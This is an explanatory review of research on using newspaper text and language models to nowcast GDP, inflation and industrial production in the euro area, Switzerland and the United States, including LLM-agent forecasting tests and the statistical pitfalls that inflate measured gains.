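Translating millions of articles is expensive and can change the tone of a sentence before the program scores it. Manuel Medina Magro and Lorena Saiz avoided translation by using word lists in the newspapers' own languages. A September 2025 abstract on the ECB's *Manuel Medina Magro* page describes the resulting indices, which measure perceptions of the economy, the labour market and inflation in Germany, France, Italy and Spain.

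SUERF's *What can newspaper articles reveal about the euro area economy* defines a country's daily score as the number of positive articles minus the number of negative ones, divided by all relevant articles that mention the country. With 60 positive and 90 negative articles out of 200, the score is −0.15. Unlike the sums in Barbaglia and colleagues' American study, this score doesn't change when only the amount of coverage changes.

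The researchers found the indices useful for forecasting both GDP and inflation. Two choices in how they built the indices could affect such tests. The euro-area index is a simple average of the countries, so Spain counts as much as Germany, whose economy is more than twice as large. The researchers also rescaled the newspapers' scores to have similar volatility over the whole period before the pandemic. The early scores therefore reflect a little information from later in that period, but this probably makes little difference.

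To show that native-language scoring is better, and not just cheaper, researchers would have to score the same articles both ways and compare the nowcasts.

### Nineteen countries, with and without the pandemic

Babii and colleagues extended the news indicators to all 19 countries that then used the euro. They nowcast euro-area GDP from 64 economic and financial series, using the vintages available at each date, and added daily news about the economy, employment and inflation. The news came from about 2.5 million articles published by *The Economist*, Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal* from 2005 to 2022. The researchers drew their topic keywords from terms in GDELT's Global Knowledge Graph but took no articles from GDELT.

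They combined the nowcasts of three models and repeated the exercise without news. The table converts their relative errors into percentage points of GDP growth.

| Test period | Date of nowcast | RMSE without news | RMSE with news | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | Two months before the quarter's end | 0.165 | 0.154 | 6.6% |
| 2016–2019 | One month before | 0.172 | 0.166 | 3.9% |
| 2016–2019 | End of quarter | 0.136 | 0.129 | 5.2% |
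| 2016–2022 | Two months before the quarter's end | 3.48 | 3.44 | 1.1% |
| 2016–2022 | One month before | 3.03 | 2.97 | 2.0% |
| 2016–2022 | End of quarter | 2.44 | 2.41 | 1.1% |

Before the pandemic, news reduced the error by about 0.01 point. Eurostat publishes GDP growth to one decimal place, so users of the nowcast would not have noticed the difference. The gain was largest at the end of the quarter's first month, as the ECB work would suggest, but it was almost as large at the end of the quarter. The sample covers only 16 quarters, and the two versions were not tested for a significant difference, so these figures can't show whether the benefit of news faded as the quarter went on.

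Including the pandemic makes the gain larger in percentage points but smaller as a percentage of the error. The results that include it almost entirely reflect errors made during the pandemic. For the simplest model, which used only euro-area totals, the 16 earlier quarters account for about 0.2% or less of the total squared error across all 28 quarters.

The best choice of model depends even more on the period. One model estimated a single set of relationships for all 19 countries and then combined the national nowcasts. With the best weights, its error was 28% to 34% smaller than the simplest model's over the full period, but 64% to 117% larger before the pandemic. Separate regressions for each country did well in the calm years and much less well afterwards. Combining models improved accuracy in both periods, which is more useful to forecasters who don't know when the next crisis will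 start.

The single-relationship model also often selected news indicators, especially those about inflation, though rarely those about employment. It never selected the daily exchange-rate and share-price series. This weakens the suspicion that newspapers merely repeat the financial markets, although the test began after the euro-area debt crisis, when the overlap between news and markets would have been greatest.

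### Greater need, fewer articles

In principle, news could help most in countries whose statistics are slow or incomplete. Babii and colleagues report the contribution of news only for the euro area as a whole, so their results don't show whether it was larger where national data were late. Small countries don't necessarily have slower data, either. The researchers say Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg have better and more timely survey data than Germany or France, and believe this is one reason including small countries improved the euro-area nowcast.

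Even the euro-area data have gaps. Luxembourg lacks three of the survey series, Ireland lacks four series on industrial turnover, and both Ireland and Malta lack the questions about what limits construction. The researchers filled these gaps with euro-area figures, which cannot show a purely local slump. Still, all 19 countries have monthly statistics and business surveys that many poorer economies don't, so the data shortage in this study is mild.

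International newspapers also publish little about small countries. The three sources together published fewer than 12,000 articles a month on average, and only sentences about one of the three topics could count toward a country's indicator. The newspapers are more likely to cover a small economy when something has gone wrong, so an ordinary recovery may barely show up in the data.

Assigning articles to a country is harder too. The keywords for Belgium include "Brussels" and "EU capital", so a sentence that uses "Brussels" to mean the European Commission, such as one about a cut to its economic forecast, could count as Belgian news. "Frankfurt", where the ECB has its headquarters, is a keyword for Germany. Germany has enough domestic coverage to dilute such mistakes, but they can make up much of a smaller country's indicator. Misclassified European news might even improve a nowcast of the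 whole euro area, which would make the Belgian indicator look like a better measure of Belgium than it is.

A hypothetical comparison shows how thin coverage can cancel a greater need. Take the standard deviation of 3.9 points in tone between articles that Klimin found in GDELT, and suppose that a country's true monthly tone has a standard deviation of 0.3. The share of the indicator's variance that is real is then

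reliability = 0.3² / (0.3² + 3.9²/N)

where N is the number of unrelated articles in a month. With 2,500 articles the reliability is 0.94, and with 25 it is 0.13.

Suppose that perfectly measured news would explain 5% of the remaining squared error in a large country with good surveys, and 20% in a small country without them. Multiplying by the reliability gives 4.7% for the large country with 2,500 articles and 2.6% for the small one with 25. These correspond to reductions in RMSE of 2.4% and 1.3%. Although news is potentially four times as informative in the small country, it helps the forecaster about half as much. The small country would need about 50 unrelated articles a month to match the large country's reduction, and with 250 its RMSE would fall by 6.2%.

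A small local newspaper archive could be more useful than a much larger international one that seldom mentions the country. GDELT has an advantage because it monitors many local outlets, but its duplicate articles and changing mix of sources can distort an average more in a country with few newsrooms.

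## Language models that read the news or make the nowcast

Most of the news indicators above come from word lists or topic models, which ignore much of a sentence's context. Language models use that context, and central bank researchers now use them to score articles. Other researchers skip the indicator and ask a model with web search for the nowcast.

### A Swiss index trained on invented articles

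At the Swiss National Bank, Beck, Eckert and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring economic outlook in the news*, built a monthly index from about 27 million German and French articles that 159 Swiss media outlets have published since 1999. Their licence forbids sending the articles to outside servers. Cost mattered too, since by their estimate GPT-4o would have charged over $30,000 to score the archive, while their own method needs about $100 of computing. It has five steps:

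1. A small language model on the bank's own hardware turns each article into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. Articles with similar content get similar numbers, whichever language they are in.
2. A neural network selects the articles about the economy. It learned to do this from newspapers that label their sections, and 95% of the articles it accepted in a test were relevant. About 3.1 million articles remain.
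3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial language model, writes 256 invented news articles, half with a clearly good economic outlook and half with a clearly bad one.
4. A logistic regression learns to tell the embeddings of the good articles from those of the bad ones.
5. The regression gives each real article a probability of having a good outlook. The monthly average of these probabilities is the index.

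The regression works almost like a comparison of distances. Up to scale, an article's score is roughly x·(p − n), where x is its embedding and p and n are the average embeddings of the good and bad invented articles. If embeddings had two numbers instead of 1,024, with p = (0.6, 0.8) and n = (0.8, 0.6), then p − n would be (−0.2, 0.2). A real article at (0.5, 0.9) would score −0.10 + 0.18 = 0.08, and one at (0.9, 0.5) would score −0.08. An article about empty order books can score low even if it doesn't contain any words from a word list.

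Two people checked the scores by classifying 75 real articles each. They agreed with the model on 83% of all the articles and on 93% of those with very high or very low scores. The sample came only from the lowest 5%, the middle 10% and the highest 5% of scores, so it is weak evidence of how well the model scores the other 80% of articles.

The researchers first tried short statements they had written themselves, and found that texts resembling real articles improved the index significantly. If they judged the improvement by how closely the index followed GDP, the design already reflects some of the outcomes it later had to predict.

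### Errors against surveys and a dictionary

Near the end of each quarter, a regression on the previous quarter's growth and one indicator forecasts Switzerland's year-on-year GDP growth for the current quarter and the next two. The benchmark uses only the previous quarter's growth. The table gives the relative RMSEs that Beck and colleagues reported in the December 2025 version of the paper, for a sample from 1999 to the first quarter of 2025.

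| Indicator | Current quarter | Next quarter | Two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| News index, second month of the quarter | 0.864 | 0.802 | 0.818 |
| News index, first 7 days of the third month | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.837 |
| News index, first 21 days of the third month | 0.920 | 0.780 | 0.803 |
| Dictionary index from the same archive | 0.925 | 0.911 | 0.919 |
| Purchasing managers' index, manufacturing | 0.826 | 0.800 | 0.817 |
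| Purchasing managers' index, services (from 2014) | 0.851 | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| KOF business situation survey (from 2009) | 0.996 | 1.017 | 1.017 |
| Consumer sentiment survey | 0.965 | 0.989 | 0.969 |

The monthly news index cut the error by 14% to 20%, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.08. The manufacturing survey did slightly better at all three horizons, so the abstract's claim that the index outperforms survey benchmarks does not hold for the best survey. The claim looks stronger in a later policy brief by Beck and colleagues, which uses the mean absolute error. On that measure, the index reduces errors by 12% to 23%, far more than any survey. The table uses RMSE, which gives more weight to large misses, so a few extreme quarters may explain the manufacturing survey's good result there.

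In the brief, the news index remains statistically significant in a regression that includes all the surveys and dictionary measures. This result is encouraging and more relevant to a forecaster who already has the surveys, but a significant coefficient does not guarantee a smaller out-of-sample error.

More recent news made the nowcast less accurate. When the researchers replaced the second month's index with one from the first weeks of the third month, the relative error for the current quarter rose from 0.86 to between 0.91 and 0.92. Three weeks of newer articles helped only for the next two quarters, and only slightly. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that the index's main advantage is speed.

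The language model did better than the dictionary, but the comparison was not entirely fair. The researchers translated an English economic word list into German and applied it only to the German articles. The translation could explain some of the gap. Leaving out the French articles probably mattered less, since the researchers found that these hardly affected their own index.

Most of the gain came from crises. In calm periods the index was about as accurate as the benchmark, according to the brief. The December version shows the crisis gains only in a chart, for the current quarter. A relative RMSE of 0.864 means a 25% lower mean squared error. As a rough illustration, if all of that reduction came from crisis quarters, and those quarters accounted for 80% of the benchmark's squared error, the RMSE in crisis quarters would be about 17% lower.

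The benchmark was also weak in those quarters because it missed a large, predictable part of annual growth after a slump. Suppose output falls by 6% in one spring, rises by 6% in the summer and then stays level. Annual growth is about zero the following winter, then jumps to about 6% in spring because output is now compared with the slump a year earlier. Adding up the quarterly growth figures would predict this jump, but a regression on the previous quarter's annual growth forecasts close to zero. The news index may lose some of its advantage against a benchmark that adds up the quarterly figures.

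The researchers call their test pseudo-out-of-sample. They re-estimated the regressions using only earlier quarters, but they seem to have used revised GDP figures. The test also ends before the episodes that best show the index's speed. In 2025 the index fell within days of the American tariff announcement of 2 April, recovered when the United States paused the tariffs a week later, and fell again in August after the United States announced a 39% tariff on Swiss goods. A policymaker would have seen those movements weeks before any survey, but nobody has yet published a test of whether they improved a forecast.

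### Growth sentiment at the BIS and survey releases at the ECB

In *Parsing the pulse*, Kwon, Park and colleagues (2025) at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) used commercial language models to build an index from about 200,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles published between January 2000 and April 2025. GPT-4.1 mini selected the articles with clear news about growth or inflation, and GPT-5 mini labelled each one as positive or negative and identified the cause, such as weak demand or a supply disruption. The index is the number of positive labels minus the number of negative ones. In a manual check of 300 articles, the models got the direction wrong in fewer than 2%.

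The size of the forecasting gain depends heavily on which of two versions of the benchmark is used. One fits an equation for next month and applies it repeatedly to reach longer horizons. The other, a local projection, fits a separate regression for each horizon.

| Target | Months ahead | Gain over repeated one-month forecasts | Gain over separate regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | 1 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
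| Payroll employment | 6 | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| Chicago Fed activity index | 6 | 19.9% | 6.9% |
| Chicago Fed activity index | 12 | 42.5% | 0.3% |
| Chicago Fed activity index | 24 | 78.4% | 1.5% |

The 78% gain reflects a faulty benchmark, whose RMSE at 24 months was 5.15, compared with 0.84 for a separate regression on the same past data. An equation that multiplies the latest value by slightly more than one could cause such a large error, since a factor of 1.07 applied 24 times turns 1 into about 5. The gains of 2% to 7% over separate regressions at horizons of up to six months are more believable, though neither benchmark includes a survey.

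Kwon and colleagues compared their index with industrial production growth but did not forecast production. They found almost no correlation in the same month (−0.02), although the index tended to move ahead of production growth.

*Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT*, an ECB working paper by de Bondt and Sun (2025), scores the news releases that accompany the purchasing managers' index. Kwon and colleagues cite it as evidence that such scores improve nowcasts of euro-area GDP. Like the purchasing managers' comments that improved the Federal Reserve's forecasts of industrial production, these releases are much closer to firms than newspaper articles are. But they come out with the index, so the text is available no earlier than the index and is useful only if it contains something the numbers leave out.

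### Agreement with human readers

Language models seem to judge the tone of an article better than word lists. Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models*, used FinBERT, a 2019 model that classifies financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative. They recruited 444 people to rate 588 financial articles on a five-point scale, with three ratings per article. FinBERT's scores correlated at about 0.75 with the average ratings, compared with 0.70 for two economic word lists.

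Other results in the paper make the gap look far wider. When the researchers sorted the articles into negative, neutral and positive, FinBERT's best indices agreed with the human labels 68% of the time and the dictionaries only 39%. But the researchers counted an article as positive only if its score was above 0.33 and as negative only if it was below −0.33. The dictionary scores have standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.03, so nearly every article scored by the dictionaries was classed as neutral. Cutoffs suited to each measure would have given a fairer comparison.

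FinBERT also did much better on articles held back from fitting, explaining 63% of the variation in ratings, compared with 18% and 30% for the dictionaries. The reported accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of only 59 articles, so these percentages are imprecise.

Mavillonio and colleagues did not test any macroeconomic forecast, and their articles cover only 2025. They also told their raters to judge the tone of the language, not the economic substance, so a cheerful article about a bank's cost cuts can deserve a high rating even if the cuts are bad for output.

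Averaging is another reason why better article scores may not improve a forecast. Suppose the true average tone varies from month to month by a tenth as much as tone varies between articles, and scoring errors are independent. With 100 articles a month, a method whose scores have a correlation of 0.75 with the true tone of individual articles produces a monthly series that has a correlation of 0.60 with the true monthly tone. A method with an article-level correlation of 0.70 produces a series with a correlation of 0.57. With 10,000 articles a month, the monthly correlations are 0.991 and 0.990, so reducing independent scoring errors barely improves a series built from a large archive. A language model is more likely to help with errors that all go in one direction, such as counting military strikes as labour unrest.

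### Hindsight in the model

A language model's training data usually includes not only past figures but also accounts of what happened after an old article appeared, and this hindsight can affect how it scores the article. Suppose a newspaper reported in August 2007 that a bank had closed two small funds and that analysts saw no wider danger. Readers at the time might have found the article neutral. A model trained on later accounts of the financial crisis may score it as bad news, which would make the index fall before output does. The problem is likely to be worst for 2008 and 2020, which people have written about extensively and which also account for much of the gain in tests of news indicators.

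Kwon and colleagues scored each article in a separate session, which stops one article from influencing the score of another. They say this prevents knowledge of the future from affecting the scores, but it doesn't remove what the models learned in training. The models were from 2025, so their training data could have covered most of the test period.

The Swiss method leaves less room for hindsight because Claude never sees a real article, but the invented articles can still contain hindsight. In one published example, rising interest rates and high inflation hit technology shares, and Meta's shares fall by more than 60%, much as they did in 2022. A regression trained on such texts might also score rising interest rates as bad news in 2006, when the Swiss economy was growing strongly.

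To test for this, Beck and colleagues replaced the invented articles with 256 real ones from 2012. The new index had a correlation of 0.96 with the original. But they had picked the articles with the highest and lowest scores from the original model, so the new regression was trained to reproduce the old one and a high correlation was almost guaranteed. They also kept the same embedding model, which is much more recent than 2012. Choosing the articles by human ratings would have been a better test. Comparing accuracy before and after April 2024, when Claude's training data ended, isn't informative yet either, because the forecasting test includes only four later quarters.

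In a 2025 study by Gao and co-authors, cited by Zhao and colleagues, telling language models to answer as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date only partly suppressed later facts. The study concerns recall of facts, so it doesn't show how much hindsight inflates a news index.

Researchers can also mask names and dates before scoring, so that "Lehman Brothers" becomes "a bank". Masking may not hide when an article was written, since one about closed schools and full intensive care units is obviously from 2020. It may also remove names that matter to a fair reading of the text.

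A cleaner remedy is to use a model whose training text ends before the test period begins. FinBERT, for example, was trained before the pandemic, so researchers could compare its scores for articles from early 2020 with those of a current model. A large difference would suggest hindsight but not prove it, because current models also understand text better. Doing the same for 2008 would require a model trained only on text from before the financial crisis, and far less of that text exists in digital form.

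None of these remedies is enough for a model that can search the web. When Zhao and colleagues let GPT-5 continue nowcasting after three official releases, its estimates moved to the published figures within a day. The only safe way to test such a system is to have it estimate figures that don't exist yet.

### Hourly nowcasts of sixteen indicators

LiveMacroEval, which Zhao and colleagues presented in August 2026, is a test of this kind. They gave web search to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, and asked each for a new nowcast every hour from the last week of the month being estimated until the official release. The nowcasts covered sixteen US indicators for November 2025 to March 2026, so the models had at most five industrial production figures to predict.

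The main benchmark is the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists. The researchers give no average error for industrial production over the whole period, but they plot errors for the February and March figures combined. The models' early estimates for those months were far from the outcome and improved sharply as the release approached. In the final days, Claude and Qwen3 matched or narrowly beat the consensus.

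All the nowcasts for March failed. The table shows the last nowcasts before release for the three sharpest reversals in the test, as percent changes from the previous month.

| | Industrial production, March | Durable goods orders, February | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | −0.5 | −1.4 | +1.7 |
| Bloomberg consensus | +0.1 | −1.2 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | +0.30 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
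| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.19 | −0.25 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.20 | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-80B | +0.15 | +0.89 | +0.60 |

All four models predicted growth in industrial production and were less accurate than the consensus, which was itself less accurate than a forecast of zero. Zhao and colleagues attribute such reversals in industrial production to energy output, which also misled anyone who relied on factory surveys in autumn 2026. They chose these three cases because the misses were clear, so the table exaggerates the models' usual disadvantage.

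The February and March results for the other indicators were mixed. Near the release, every model had smaller errors than the consensus on payroll employment, producer prices and the survey of service firms, but none did on consumer prices, retail sales or consumer spending.

### Why the market-based scores say little about output

Zhao and colleagues prefer a score based on share prices, because a plain sum of errors depends on each indicator's units. For each release, they multiply the gap between a model's nowcast and the consensus by the usual effect of such a surprise on share prices. They then compare this predicted movement with the actual one, from five minutes before the release to thirty minutes after it. The score is

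(S_consensus − S_model) / (S_consensus + S_model)

where each S is a sum of squared errors in predicting the price movement, and the consensus always predicts no movement. If a model predicts a rise of 10 hundredths of a percent and prices rise by 20, the sums are 400 and 100 and the score is 0.6. A score of zero means that the model did as well as the consensus.

GPT-5 scored +0.004, effectively a tie. Qwen3-235B and Claude scored about −0.03, and Qwen3-80B scored −0.12, no better than a statistical model that used only each indicator's own past. GPT-5's small lead disappears, and its score falls to −0.017, if the median nowcast from the day before each release replaces the last nowcast.

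Industrial production hardly affects these results. A typical surprise in it moves share prices by about 0.005%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Its weight in the score is 0.08%, compared with 33% for consumer prices. The average model still gets a slightly positive score for industrial production, despite getting the direction wrong in March. The other months could explain this, but so could chance, because a model that is wrong about output can still gain if its error is in the direction that shares happened to move.

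The researchers also simulated hourly bets on GDP, consumer prices and unemployment on Polymarket, a prediction market. All four models made money on GDP, and three did better than the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow. GPT-5 made 1,423 bets in March alone, but all the GDP bets depended on one official figure, so they amount to a single success.

### Smaller departures from the consensus

A second live test, in July and August 2026, suggests that the models' estimates were too bold. It compared a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent with a team in which one agent collected the evidence, another checked it and a third reconciled their estimates. The team's average error, scaled to the usual size of each indicator, was 0.18, compared with 0.48 for the single agent and 0.35 for GPT-5.

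Let κ be the size of a model's departures from the consensus relative to the actual surprises, and let φ be the correlation between the two. The model's squared error, as a multiple of the consensus's, is then

1 + κ² − 2κφ

This is below 1 only when κ is smaller than 2φ, so a model with little ability to predict surprises should stay close to the consensus. With each indicator weighted by its effect on share prices, the team had κ = 0.21 and φ = 0.19, which gives 0.96, or a squared error 4% below that of the consensus. The single agent had κ = 0.72 and φ = −0.59, which gives 2.4. The reported success rates are consistent with a sample of only 13 releases, so the team's 4% advantage may well be luck. The case for staying close to the consensus is stronger because it follows from the formula.

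Both tests used models from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what language models can do. Better models do not solve the shortage of data, however, because industrial production has only twelve new figures a year.

### What the agents read

LiveMacroEval also does not isolate the value of news. Zhao and colleagues examined 7,078 explanations that GPT-5 gave for its nowcasts in summer 2026. Official statistical sources, led by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, accounted for 62% of the citations. Only 9% of the explanations showed explicit arithmetic. Where the researchers could compare a calculation with GPT-5's forecast, the two differed about 70% of the time. GPT-5 described an adjustment in 40% of those cases.

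The models' inputs may also have included the consensus forecast. The researchers found no sign that the models copied it. The final nowcasts typically differed from the consensus by 0.42 of a standard deviation of past surprises, and the gap did not close as the release approached. The researchers argue that models can't look up the Bloomberg consensus because it is behind a paywall. But in their summer test, they took the consensus from Investing.com's public calendar, and 1.5% of GPT-5's citations were to that site.

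A test of whether news helps would run the same agents twice for each release, once with newspapers and once with only official data, surveys and prices. LiveMacroEval has the infrastructure to do this, and after a few years of industrial production figures, the difference in errors would begin to show how much the articles add.

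## Why measured gains shrink under stricter tests

The table compares the main tests of news indicators. Gains are reductions in RMSE unless otherwise noted, and a negative figure means adding news made the forecasts less accurate.

| Study | Target and horizon | Benchmark | Type of test | Sample | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilly and colleagues | Industrial production, ten countries, next month | Past output, oil, shipping costs | Out-of-sample, no vintages | 2015–2020 | −1.1% to 1.3% |
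| Tilly and Livan | Industrial production, three countries, next month | Past output, oil, shipping costs | Out-of-sample, no vintages | 2015–2020 | 0.5% to 1.3% |
| Ulbricht and colleagues | German industrial production, next 1 to 12 months | Past output | Real-time | 2005–2014 | 9% at 1 month, 23% at 12 |
| Feuerriegel and Gordon | German industrial production, 1 to 24 months ahead | Past output | Out-of-sample | About 2008–2016 | −1.3% at 1 month, 27% at 12 |
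| Ardia and colleagues | US industrial production, next 1 to 12 months | Large official panel, surveys, financial data | Real-time | 2001–2016 | Significant only at 9 and 12 months |
| Barbaglia and colleagues, US study | US industrial production, up to 4 months before release | Past output, activity and financial indices | Real-time | 2002–2019 | At most 1.2% |
| Barbaglia and colleagues, European study | GDP, five countries, up to 16 months before release | Official monthly data, surveys | Partly real-time | 2007–2019 | Over 11% at the best horizons |
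| Barbaglia and colleagues, pandemic study | GDP, four countries, current quarter | The same models without alternative data | Pseudo-real-time | 2011–2019 | Probably 10% to 15% in absolute error, from all alternative data |
| Ellingsen and colleagues | US consumption, current quarter | Large official panel, compared with news alone | Real-time | 1996–2020 | 7% after one month, −12% after three |
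| Babii and colleagues | Euro-area GDP, current quarter | 64 series, including surveys | Real-time | 2016–2019 | 4% to 7% |
| Beck and colleagues | Swiss GDP, current quarter | Past GDP growth | Pseudo-out-of-sample | 1999–2025 | 14% |

Nearly all the one-month figures for industrial production are within 1.3% of zero. The exception is the 9% for Germany, which was measured against a very weak benchmark. Larger gains mostly appear at long horizons, against benchmarks that contain only past values, or for targets other than industrial production. But the studies differ in several ways at once, so the table can't show how much each difference contributes. Simple calculations show how large each effect can be.

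### Six hundred series and 64 months

Two unrelated series almost never have a sample correlation of exactly zero. Over 64 months, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√63, or 0.126, so about one unrelated series in twenty will have a correlation with output growth beyond ±0.25.

Let p be the probability that one noise series exceeds a given correlation in either direction. The probability that none of 600 independent series does so is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. This equals one half when p is 0.00116, which corresponds to 3.25 standard deviations under a normal approximation. The median largest correlation among the 600 series is therefore about 0.41, or 0.40 using the exact distribution.

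Within the sample, a correlation of 0.40 explains 16% of the variance and cuts the root mean squared error (RMSE) by 8%, several times the largest gain in either GDELT study of industrial production. But the series is still noise, so using it to forecast new months raises the mean squared error by about 16% and the RMSE by 8%.

GDELT's emotion scores overlap heavily, which reduces the problem, but not by much. If 600 scores behaved like 50 independent ones, the largest chance correlation would still be about 0.31. Correlation over time makes the problem worse. When the target and the predictor have autocorrelations φ₁ and φ₂, n months hold roughly as much information about their relationship as this many independent months:

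n × (1 − φ₁φ₂) / (1 + φ₁φ₂)

If both series have a month-to-month autocorrelation of 0.7, 64 months of data carry only as much information as 22 independent months, and the largest of 600 independent chance correlations rises to about 0.65. Twelve-month growth is very persistent because consecutive monthly figures share 11 of their 12 months. Tilly and colleagues reduced the risk of large chance correlations by using monthly changes in both output and the scores.

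One remedy is to correct the p-values. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts them and multiplies the j-th smallest by the number of tests divided by j. The smallest of 600 p-values from pure noise is typically about 0.001, and the procedure raises it to about 0.7, which is not significant. However, the correction covers only the tests the researcher counts. Barbaglia and colleagues, in the in-sample part of their American study, corrected for testing 25 forecast horizons but not for testing six indicators.

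Ulbricht and colleagues describe the "reality check", a test based on forecast errors that White proposed in 2000. It compares the best model's average gain with the best gain that the same number of useless models would produce by chance, estimated by resampling the errors many times. Hansen showed in 2005 that the test is too cautious when the set includes very poor models, and he refined it by scaling each model's gain by its variability.

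### Leakage from data handling

No such correction works if the test months helped to choose the predictor. Suppose a researcher picks the best of the 600 noise series using all 64 months, then tests it on the last 48. Re-estimating the coefficient each month does not make this test out-of-sample, because the researcher chose the series partly for its chance agreement with output in those 48 months. Its correlation with output in the test months is therefore also about 0.40, and the test can show a false gain approaching 8%, less some loss from estimation error.

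Fitting partial least squares weights to the full sample causes the same problem with hundreds of series at once. Neither GDELT study of industrial production rules out that its weights were fitted this way.

Scaling on the full sample usually does less damage. If 2020 doubles a score's full-sample standard deviation, dividing by it halves the score's earlier values. In an ordinary regression, the coefficient doubles and the forecast stays the same. In partial least squares or an elastic net, the size of a series affects its weight, so later data change earlier forecasts, though they don't always improve them. Ardia and colleagues avoided this by calculating each mean and standard deviation only from the months used to fit the model.

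Monthly averages can also leak future information into a forecast. A forecast dated 15 September that uses September's average tone relies on two weeks of articles that had not yet been published. If tone averages −0.5 in the first half of the month and −1.5 in the second, the forecaster knows only the −0.5, but the finished monthly series contains −1.0. The error is largest when the news changes suddenly, as in March 2020, and those months affect the RMSE most. Smoothing with a centred moving average has the same flaw, which can be avoided by averaging only past days.

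Testing on revised official figures can make news look less useful than it was, because articles are not revised. If revisions make the official data more accurate, the benchmark gets better information than forecasters had at the time, which, as Ulbricht and colleagues point out, puts media data at a disadvantage. A stricter test, using only the figures available at the time, can therefore increase the measured gain from news.

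Researchers also have to choose which version of the outcome to score forecasts against. Ulbricht and colleagues forecast from past data vintages but measured the errors against figures as they stood in February 2015. In their American study, Barbaglia and colleagues used the second release and found similar results with the first.

### What the benchmark leaves out

A news indicator can beat a forecast based on past output just by repeating information from a business survey. Suppose output growth has a correlation of 0.5 with the survey, and news tone has a correlation of 0.8 with the survey but no other connection to output growth. Tone then has a correlation of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with output growth.

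| Information in the forecast | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Past average growth only | 1.00 |
| News tone | 0.92 |
| Survey | 0.87 |
| Survey and news tone | 0.87 |

Adding news tone produces a gain of 8% when the benchmark excludes the survey and no gain when it includes it. But the 8% gain is real if the survey isn't out yet on the forecast date. The benchmark should therefore contain exactly the data available on that date.

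The same reasoning applies to share prices, bond yields and commodity prices, which newspapers discuss every day. Of the industrial production studies in the table, only the study by Ardia and colleagues clearly included both separate business surveys and a broad set of market prices in its benchmark, and it found that news did not help at short horizons. The short-horizon gains in the European study by Barbaglia and colleagues are the best evidence that news adds information beyond surveys, but that study's benchmark had no market prices.

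Adding data series to a benchmark doesn't always make it harder to beat. A regression that estimates many coefficients from few months of data can be less accurate than a forecast of zero growth, so a fair comparison should include that simple forecast too.

### Two months out of forty

Squaring forecast errors gives extreme months much more weight. If 38 of 40 monthly forecasts miss by 1 point and the other two, made in a crisis, miss by 10, the two crisis months account for 84% of the total squared error.

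| Forecasts | RMSE | Change in RMSE | Change in mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.44 | | |
| Crisis errors fall from 10 to 9 | 2.24 | −8.3% | −3.4% |
| Ordinary errors fall from 1 to 0.9 | 2.40 | −1.5% | −6.6% |

Improving only the forecasts for the two crisis months cuts the RMSE by 8%. Improving the other 38 forecasts by a tenth instead cuts it by less than a fifth as much. The Diebold-Mariano statistic for the 8% gain is only about 1.45 because the gain comes from only two months. In Barbaglia and colleagues' pandemic nowcasts, a few crisis quarters similarly turned Spain's first-month result from a loss into a gain.

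Extreme months also distort the coefficients. Suppose that over 60 ordinary months, tone has a standard deviation of 1 and no relationship with output. Then in one crisis month, tone falls by 5 and output by 10. The regression coefficient is roughly the sum of the products divided by the sum of squared tone, or 50/(60 + 25), which is about 0.6. An ordinary fall of 1 in tone now lowers the forecast by 0.6 point, even though tone and output are unrelated in ordinary months. A typical error of 0.6 point would rise by 40%, to about 0.84. Barbaglia and colleagues consider it increasingly realistic, as the pandemic recedes, to ignore such outliers when fitting models.

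An indicator that helps only in crises may still be worth having, because that is when a nowcast matters most. Governments do little differently if growth is 0.2% instead of 0.3%, but in April 2020 they needed to know the size of the collapse. France's media indicator did signal the fall in early March. If the user's losses grow with the square of the error, RMSE gives crisis months the right weight.

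A gain during a crisis may be valuable, but that does not show it will recur. Two adjacent months in one pandemic provide about as much evidence as a single observation. In the ECB's work, the word list that best tracked the 2008–09 recession missed the collapse of 2020. Forecasters can reasonably keep a news indicator to warn of emergencies, but they should not expect it to reduce errors in an ordinary month.

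### Tests of accuracy over time

An average over the whole test can hide the fact that a model helped for two years and then stopped. In 2010 Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi published a "fluctuation test" for this problem. It takes gₜ, the benchmark's squared error minus the model's, and calculates its sum over a moving window of m months:

Fₜ = (gₜ₋ₘ₊₁ + … + gₜ) / (σ√m)

σ is the standard deviation of g, adjusted for correlation over time. The researcher plots F for every window and looks for values above a critical line. The line has to be higher than in an ordinary test because F has many chances to cross it. For example, 216 months contain nine separate 24-month windows. With an ordinary 10% test in each, a useless model would look significant in at least one window about 61% of the time.

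Barbaglia and colleagues used this test to find the episodes in which news improved their forecasts for the United States. Because the critical line already allows for the number of windows, these episodes are better evidence than favourable years picked by a researcher. However, it does not allow for the choice among six indicators, four targets and three horizons, so some of the episodes could still be due to chance.

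Finding no significant gain in the quiet periods between episodes is only weak evidence that there is none. With the variability assumed in the earlier 60-month example, RMSE over a 24-month window would have to fall by about 15% to pass even an ordinary one-sided 5% test, so a steady gain of 2% would go undetected.

### Changing relationships and changing sources

When the link between news and output changes, forecasters have to decide how much old data to keep. Ulbricht and colleagues fitted each model to the latest 60 months so that it could adapt. The Joint Research Centre's team kept all past quarters because its series were short. Estimating k coefficients from T months of data raises the mean squared error by a fraction of roughly k/T, so a model with ten coefficients has an error about 17% higher with 60 months and 7% higher with 140. But if news mattered only in the first half of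 a long sample, fitting the model to the whole sample gives a coefficient about half its earlier value, when future forecasts need one near zero.

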